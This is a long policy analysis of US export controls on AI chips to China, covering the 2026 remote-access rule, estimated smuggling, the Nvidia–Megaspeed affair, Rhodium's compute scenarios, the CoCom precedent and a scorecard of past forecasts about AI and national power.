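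The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

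Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil likely routes to China, so it also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

### Weapons below the threshold

Limits on large clusters do little about weapons that need only a small model. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They argue that Washington never defined the harm its thresholds were meant to prevent, so it had no standard of evidence to meet before it allowed H200 sales, and the decision became a negotiation over industry and competitiveness. They would prefer governments to base controls on regularly updated tests of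 what AI systems can do.

The objection is weaker for hacking and automated research, which depend on the best general models. Tests of ability also come late, since a Chinese developer will have had the chips for months or years by the time its model does well on a test of dangerous skills.

Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, suspects that the real purpose of chip controls is to protect America's economic primacy. He quotes a 2025 congressional report that describes the policy as sustaining American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's progress. The report supports the view that the motives are partly economic. But a policy with mixed motives can still limit military power, so this suspicion doesn't settle whether the controls work.

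### Smuggling, rented chips and the Nvidia affair

Chinese companies began looking for ways around the controls almost at once. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the voice-recognition company iFlytek rented access to A100 chips through third parties, and other companies bought chips from intermediaries.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. That number is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025, though above its middle estimate. A million H100s also have more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

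Part of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Ordinary servers can legally take this route, but the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

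The analysts put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. If all of them were Nvidia Blackwells, they would equal around half a million H100s, more than half of Huawei's output for the year. Some of the servers must hold ordinary processors, which would lower the figure, but chips arriving by other routes would raise it. The analysts believe the largest source is re-export from the United States.

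Renting American chips, by contrast, was legal. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation described data centres in Malaysia that serve Chinese AI companies, and Parekh argues that most of what it described was a system the American government had chosen. Counting all Chinese use of American chips as evasion therefore exaggerates how badly BIS enforced its rules, though not how much compute China got.

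A scandal at Nvidia drew wide press coverage to both routes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), in *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls*, recounts that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after leaks revealed an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials were investigating Megaspeed for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Reports described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, which Jensen Huang disputes.

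The reports about the investigation matter more for export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its work on Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also put off adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, and Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day.

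In December, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He said in his defence that Nvidia did not know (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Newsweek* reported that a Justice Department official had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

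The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement of the remote-access rule hints at a struggle inside the government. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

The rule has already disrupted trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that enforcers cannot track AI chips at scale and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries. Congress is considering further bills on remote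 access, chip security and chipmaking equipment.

### Whether the shortage is real

Moonshot's recent history is good evidence that the controls constrain Chinese AI companies. In July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). It had also turned down business partnerships in 2024 for the same reason (Huxiu, *KIMI之殇*, 2026). When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, subscribers complained about tighter limits, and one developer calculated that the old plan had allowed 1.94 times as much use as the new one.

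These episodes have other possible explanations. Chinese use of AI nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, to about 500 trillion tokens a day, and American companies also limit customers' use when demand jumps. Moonshot cut its prices for software developers by about a third in October. A company very short of chips would not normally do that unless its new model was much cheaper to run.

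Moonshot's plans are stronger evidence that Huawei's chips are not an adequate substitute for Nvidia's. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was seeking additional access to these restricted chips for a much larger model, which it would have little reason to do otherwise. But "additional" implies that Moonshot already had some, so the report is also evidence that the controls leak. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips.

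Other executives have said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. These complaints match what the companies do, though they could be a way of asking Beijing for help. Xi told a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap", in a passage Chhabra quotes.

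The gap in chip performance is a poorer guide to what the controls have achieved, because Nvidia and TSMC would probably have been ahead anyway. The bans on equipment do hold Huawei back. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027, and he gives controls much of the credit.

This evidence suggests that the controls cause a shortage and that smuggling and rentals relieve much of it. Even with these workarounds, the controls raise costs because buyers pay intermediaries, and buyers may struggle to get repairs or build one very large cluster. If the workarounds end, the controls' effect over the past four years will be a poor guide to their effect over the next four.

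### Rhodium's two scenarios

The Rhodium note estimates how the total computing power installed in the United States might compare in future with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In its transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute only through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at seven times in 2027 and then narrows. In the strict scenario, Washington shuts down smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap from six times to 12 times in 2027. The gap by 2030 depends on how well China expands its own chip production. The table also shows each ratio as a share of America's compute.

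| Policy | Weak Chinese chip production, 2030 | Strong Chinese chip production, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5x (China has 20%) | 3x (China has 33%) |
| Strict | 17x (China has 6%) | 5x (China has 20%) |

In Rhodium's figures, strong domestic production adds the same amount to China's stock under either policy, about 14 percent of America's stock. The strict scenario seems far less certain, with America's lead ranging from 17 times to five, because China starts from almost nothing and the same addition changes the ratio much more. Access to American chips, through back doors and licenses combined, also adds about 14 percent, as much in 2030 as a successful expansion of China's chip industry.

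The effect on models is smaller than these ratios suggest. Under the lag formula with g at 13, strict enforcement would add less than three months to America's lead in 2027. The 2030 results correspond to lags of five to 13 months. The effect on how many AI agents China can run is larger. If America has the same amount of compute under both policies, Chinese firms would have about 40 percent less in 2027 under strict enforcement.

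Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes. Even a government that wants to sell access has to stop smuggling, because otherwise Chinese companies would not need to accept its terms. Rhodium thinks an outcome between the two scenarios is most likely, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

Jensen Huang's main argument against the controls is that they help Huawei. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his view that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence. Chinese companies that keep using Nvidia's chips also keep using its software, and Washington can threaten to cut them off in a crisis. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* agrees that the controls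 have produced a separate Chinese system of chips and software, but concedes that they have "undoubtedly bought time".

The usual reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, aimed for China to make most of the chips it used. Chhabra argues that China's policy is to depend on nobody while making others depend on China, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. But Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so some of China's later push for self-reliance was a response to American pressure.

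That reply is convincing about the government but less so about companies. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia chips because they were better, whatever Beijing wanted. Now many of them have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and customers whose engineers find faults in its software. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Huxiu, or about a tenth of what Huawei will make this year. But Huxiu also reports that manufacturing, memory and packaging still limit supply, and controls on chipmaking equipment make the first two harder to fix.

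The H200 is a useful test of Huang's argument about leverage. Washington offered the chip from January, and by July almost none had gone to China. American conditions may have put some buyers off. But Rhodium also describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to promote self-reliance, and threatening to cut off the chips gives Washington no leverage over a country that does not depend on them. Renting out computing power may offer better leverage than selling chips, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once, while a chip cannot be taken back after it is sold.

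On Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement would not give China more compute by 2030 than the transactional policy, even on the assumption most favourable to Huang. Suppose China's chip industry succeeds only because of strict controls and would fail under the transactional policy. China would then have 20 percent of America's compute in 2030 under either policy. If the controls made less difference to the industry's success, strict enforcement would leave China with less compute than the transactional policy would. But if Huang's assumption held, strict enforcement would also leave China with a strong chip industry of its own at the end of the decade, which would matter afterwards.

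Chip controls also cost American companies money. When Washington blocked H20 chip sales to China in 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that even some supporters of tighter controls accept "clear and mounting economic costs" for the sake of security. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which is one reason Rhodium doubts Washington will commit to strict enforcement.

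### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which restricted computers among other goods. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of relying on its own designs. The first copies appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began shipping the originals. The Soviet Union also got computers through smugglers, and in 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized American VAX computers on their way there.

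The Soviet Union therefore obtained computers despite the controls, but the controls probably helped to keep it behind. How much they helped is unclear, because Soviet industry was also bad at spreading its own inventions. Copying also created dependence, because a country that reproduces last decade's machine has to wait for others to build the next one before it can copy it.

CoCom also shows why allies matter. Drawing on her time as the State Department's under secretary for arms control, Jenkins (2026) argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* that export controls work best when other suppliers restrict similar goods. She adds that if Washington seems willing to trade its rules for revenue, other countries will take those rules less seriously.

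Fixed performance limits on computer exports became outdated in the years after CoCom. The limit for sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7 billion theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002, because ordinary processors had become so fast that a lower limit made little sense. Advanced AI chips differ in that only a few companies make them. But the H200 decision also relaxed a fixed limit, and newer chips will bring pressure to relax it again.

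A larger difference, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, is that the Soviet economy was mostly separate from America's, while Chinese supply chains are closely tied to American industry. This gives Washington more to withhold than it had in the Cold War, but it also gives Chinese buyers more places to find chips and American companies more to lose.

### Three years or fifteen

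ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats timelines as central to the dispute. Denying China chips hurts it most right away, while any boost to its self-reliance builds up over years. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that the window for controls was "now—not later", because it thought powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the same logic as half of a strategy in which controls hold China back while American investment speeds up progress towards AGI.

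Rhodium's figures for 2027 can illustrate the trade-off. Say China has a twelfth of America's compute under strict controls and a seventh under looser ones. If denial also makes China's compute grow faster every year afterwards, the two paths eventually meet. They meet after t years if the yearly growth factor is larger by:

extra growth = (12/7)^(1/t) − 1

| When AI's main effects arrive | Extra growth at which denial stops helping |
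|---|---|
| After 3 years | 20% a year |
| After 5 years | 11% a year |
| After 10 years | 6% a year |
| After 15 years | 4% a year |

A 20 percent increase means, for example, that China's compute grows 3 times a year instead of 2.5. Denying China chips would have to help Chinese chipmakers enormously to raise growth that much within three years, so a short timeline favours tight controls. Over 15 years, growth of 2.6 times a year instead of 2.5 would be enough to cancel the initial loss, so a modest boost to self-reliance would leave China better off than if America had kept selling it chips.

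The calculation assumes that the boost lasts for the whole period, which favors the critics. Chinese chipmakers would more likely grow fast while they catch up and then slow down as they approach the frontier. But the calculation leaves out the money and influence that America would lose in the meantime. These losses count against denial and grow with time.

Huang and his allies see self-improving AI as another step in normal progress, according to Rhodium, while Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls expect a brief and decisive window. Each side's view of the controls follows fairly directly from its view of the timeline. The acceleration that METR measured gives some support to a shorter timeline, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon faster progress will reach factories and armed forces, where most of the effects on national power would occur.

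Controls on equipment fit both timelines better than controls on chips, because they slow the growth of China's own chip industry, which is what makes denying it chips risky in the long run. But they depend on the Netherlands and Japan, and China will eventually build its own machines. The worst policy on either timeline may be the one Rhodium expects, in which controls are repeatedly tightened and relaxed. This gives Chinese companies more reason to prepare to do without Nvidia while still supplying them with chips in the meantime.

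## What the forecasts assumed and how they have fared

People have been predicting AI's effect on national power for almost a decade, and some of their deadlines have passed. Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too cautious. Forecasts that China would catch up with or overtake America have a worse record, often because the forecaster expected the wrong input to matter most.

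### China's targets for 2020 and 2025

The plan that China's State Council issued in 2017 has both vague and precise goals. In DigiChina's translation, the precise goals concern the annual size of the "core" AI industry.

| Target year | Target for the core industry | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | 51 billion in 2019; 303 billion in 2020 on another count |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 400 billion by June 2022; over 1.2 trillion in 2025 |
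| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | passed in 2025 |

China appears to have met its 2030 target five years early, but the figures for 2019 and 2020 raise doubts about the measure. A vice minister gave the 2019 figure of 51 billion yuan in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The 2020 figure of 303 billion comes from a government research academy. Xinhua reported it as growth of 15 percent in a year, which implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice minister's figure, probably because the academy counted more than the core industry. Depending on the definition, China either reached twice its 2020 target or missed it by more than half. Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022) reports the minister's announcement that the industry had reached its 2025 target three years early.

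The plan assumed that a large AI industry would bring leadership in AI. It also called for "some technologies and applications" to be world-leading by 2025, a modest goal that China has met. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), Chinese open-source models ranked first in the world in downloads. A harder goal for 2025 was to make AI the main force behind China's industrial upgrading, but at the end of that year about 70 percent of larger manufacturers had yet to adopt it. China is also still weak in high-end chips, which the plan listed as a weakness in 2017.

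### Lee, Allison and the bet on data

Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil, said in September 2018 that China would take the lead in AI within five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). In a radio interview the same month, WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), he said his reason was that "we are now past the era of research." In his view, the remaining work was to apply known methods, which the country with the most engineers and data would do best. A slide from one of his presentations, hosted by NYU (2020), reads, "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI".

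The five years ended in September 2023. In May 2024, Lee said that until then "none of the Chinese chatbots or tools have been good enough" to give China its own ChatGPT moment (Fortune, 2024). He was launching a rival product, so he had a motive to criticize competitors, but his remark is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead. A profile in The Wire China put China's AI sector at a quarter the size of America's and quoted a New York University professor who called the prediction "premature".

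Lee wrongly assumed that research was over. Large language models came from further research and learned mainly from public text, so data from China's hundreds of millions of shoppers and phone users gave it little help in building them. His forecast has held up better for applications, especially those that combine software with manufacturing. VentureBeat reported that he told Silicon Valley executives the Chinese company Unitree was furthest ahead in affordable humanoid robots.

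Chinese models have also come much closer to American ones. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Lee told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas (The News International). He had previously thought it was six to nine months behind in everything. A Stanford report quoted by Fortune (2026) found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) still placed America ahead in models, research and citations, though one expert quoted there called the gap in models "narrow and fragile". If China did take the lead next year, it would be four years later than Lee forecast, and published research, distillation and good engineering would explain the lead better than his theory about data.

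Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made a more careful version of the same argument in 2019. His National Interest article *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* describes China as "on a trajectory to overtake the United States in the decade ahead". Allison thought America might avoid this if it mobilised a national effort, or if the next decade's progress came from breakthroughs instead of implementation, in which case he gave America the advantage. Breakthroughs did drive progress, so his second exception covers much of what happened, and the decade he forecast still has three years left.

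Allison's indicators have held up less well than his conclusion. He wrote that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power", and noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers while America had 116. That count gives the smallest machine the same weight as the largest. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that by May 2025 America had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Allison also reported that China received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018 and America 40 percent. American cloud companies now spend about seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centres.

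Allison expected America to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade. He was right, and that lead has mattered more to frontier models than China's advantages in mobile payments or face recognition.

He also cited a forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that China would overtake America in the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. China publishes the most AI papers, according to The Wire China. America still led in citations in 2026, which is evidence against the 2025 prediction but not conclusive, because a country can lead in total citations without leading in the top 1 percent.

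### Aschenbrenner's chips

In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner warned against writing China off. China had shown that it could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100, and he wrote that "7nm is enough!" He saw "at least a very reasonable chance" that China would make these chips on a large scale within a few years, but admitted that nobody knew how many it could produce or how many of them would work.

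Aschenbrenner was about half right. He treated the logic chip as the hard part, and expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. SMIC can make plenty of AI dies, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. China has the electricity, but for now it lacks the chips to use it. An energy analyst quoted by Fortune said that the country's reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, had never fallen below 80 percent. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, so Aschenbrenner could still be right by 2028.

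Aschenbrenner also made a forecast that has attracted less attention. He thought American companies' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, unless China stole them. With g at 13, the earlier formula for the lag between models would put China about 20 months behind if the US had a tenfold advantage in algorithms on top of a sevenfold advantage in chips. Chinese models trail by three to eight months, so either the advantage in algorithms was never that large or most of it leaked, and he did predict leaks.

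### Forecasts of what AI can do

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. With 2026 nearly over, AI already does better than almost everyone at mathematics and at finding software flaws, but this autumn models failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had just devised. His forecast assumes that AI's abilities will keep broadening until few gaps are left. Nobody has specified what "almost all things" covers, so people may still disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

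Other forecasts are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
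|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
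| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem that famous by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

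He says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to the older trend, but it did not. He also misread low scores. If a score keeps doubling, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a test on which AI scores 4 percent may be much closer to solved than it looks.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the results fit his 2025 argument that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But anyone can check the numbers, and he probably wouldn't have featured his own misses so prominently if he had chosen forecasts to make himself look good. The errors also weren't all in the same direction. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

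### Why this does not confirm the forecasts about power

Forecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities but were still right that the economy would look much the same, as the last row of Todd's table shows. If they had seen the true FrontierMath scores in advance, some would probably have wrongly predicted an economic boom by now. So far, faster progress in AI has not meant faster effects on the things that make countries powerful.

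A forecast about national power also needs more to go right than a forecast about AI alone. Suppose someone in 2025 gave a 30 percent chance that AI would reach a certain level by 2027, and a 20 percent chance that reaching it would let one country dominate the rest. The chance of both is 6 percent. If AI does reach that level, the combined chance rises to 20 percent, but that 20 percent is still an untested guess. AI's progress would be equally consistent with a guess of 1 percent for the second step.

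*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes a similar problem for AI systems that make forecasts. They now match or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they are equally good at conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nearly all claims about AI and power are conditional. If America keeps a 12-month lead and China does not attack Taiwan, nobody will see what China would have done had the lead been three months.

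Most such claims also lack a date or a measure. Putin did not say when the leader in AI would rule the world, and Amodei did not define a "commanding lead". A testable claim would be, for example, that if Chinese models stay within six months of American ones, China's GDP will rise from about 65 percent of America's to over 80 percent by 2031. But this would still be a poor test of AI's influence, because exchange rates and a property slump could change the ratio just as much.

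### Three assumptions that divide the forecasters

Many disputes about national power rest on different assumptions about AI. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government. They describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three either-or questions: whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to build the most advanced AI.

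| Forecaster | How far AI will go | How easy it is to copy | What China is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2018 | Applications of known methods | Easy, since Americans publish their research | Concentrating on applications |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence | Easy until American labs improve their security | Not racing yet, but likely to start |
| Amodei, 2025 | Smarter than almost all people | Hard without millions of chips | Competing hard, but short of chips |
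| Graylin, 2026 | Steady progress with no finish line | Easy | Putting ordinary AI to work |

A policy that makes sense in one scenario can do harm in another. If superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows. If AI levels off and copying is easy, they think controls would help less and might hinder sales of American systems abroad. The value of chip controls also depends on why copying is easy. They would be nearly useless against a China with good chips of its own, but could still delay one that relied on distillation or theft.

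The answers to the three questions affect one another, as the essay partly recognises. According to the essay, China would "flip into racing mode overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so China would probably not stay relaxed for long after that. American policy also changes the answers, since controls make copying harder.

Events since the essay appeared in February only partly fit its categories. The essay pairs "bounded" AI, which levels off, with "jagged" AI, which is brilliant at some tasks and weak at others. AI in 2026 is jagged but shows no sign of levelling off. As the essay foresaw, the ease of copying also differs between models and chips. Chinese companies match American models within months but cannot match American chips.

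### Whether China is racing for the frontier

Chinese policy documents support both readings. The 2017 plan includes the goal of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology by 2030. The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 puts more emphasis on using AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a strategy for winning the AI race by spreading AI through the economy. A Chinese official quoted on gov.cn listed six priority areas, which include industry, consumption and public welfare but not superintelligence. The initiative aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, targets that MERICS, a German research institute on China, regards as aspirations.

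Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as "two inseparable pillars" rather than choosing between them, and that Beijing and several provinces have had programmes for artificial general intelligence since 2020. Official statements from 2026 fit this view quite well. In its March work report, the government promised both large-scale commercial use of AI and "hyper-scale" computing clusters. Xinhua (2026) reported that in January eight departments set goals of securing China's own supply of core AI technologies by 2027 and making deep use of three to five large general models in manufacturing.

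Lee now thinks Americans misread Chinese companies, which he says want profit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). Segal, by contrast, has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command and steers private companies towards its own goals. Even if Lee is right, the profit motive doesn't rule out a race, since OpenAI and Anthropic also want to make money and are racing.

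China's handling of scarce chips is better evidence than any of these statements. Moonshot has sought more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as a company racing for the frontier would. Yet Beijing has discouraged companies from relying on American chips, even when Washington was willing to sell the H200. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would have wanted every chip it could get. So China's leading companies seem to be racing, while its government is willing to accept somewhat slower progress now to depend less on America later. The government's approach could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes.

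### Who gains from each forecast

Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Lee's slides present his argument that China would win alongside an advertisement for five AI companies in his fund's portfolio, together worth $23 billion. Allison developed his warning with an unnamed "prominent leader in the technology industry". American AI companies gain from chip controls, which Sullivan and Feldman include among policies that amount to "an implicit subsidy for the domestic AI industry". Sullivan was in office when Washington introduced those controls, so he had no obvious reason to describe them that way. Nvidia gains from looser rules. Defence ministries and the commissions that advise them get money more easily when a rival looks strong. Among the critics, scholars have theories to defend, some investors own shares in Chinese companies, and Chinese ministers have an interest in announcing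 that they have met targets early.

Commercial motives do not show that a forecast is wrong. If they did, Anthropic and Nvidia, which want opposite policies, would both be wrong about whether chip controls weaken China. The forecast may also come before the motive, since a person who expects AI to transform the world has a good reason to start an AI company. Company leaders had the most to gain from exaggerating AI's progress, but in Todd's scoring their forecasts were closer to the outcome than those of the disinterested superforecasters. This is some evidence for their forecasts about AI, but little for their claims about the balance of power.
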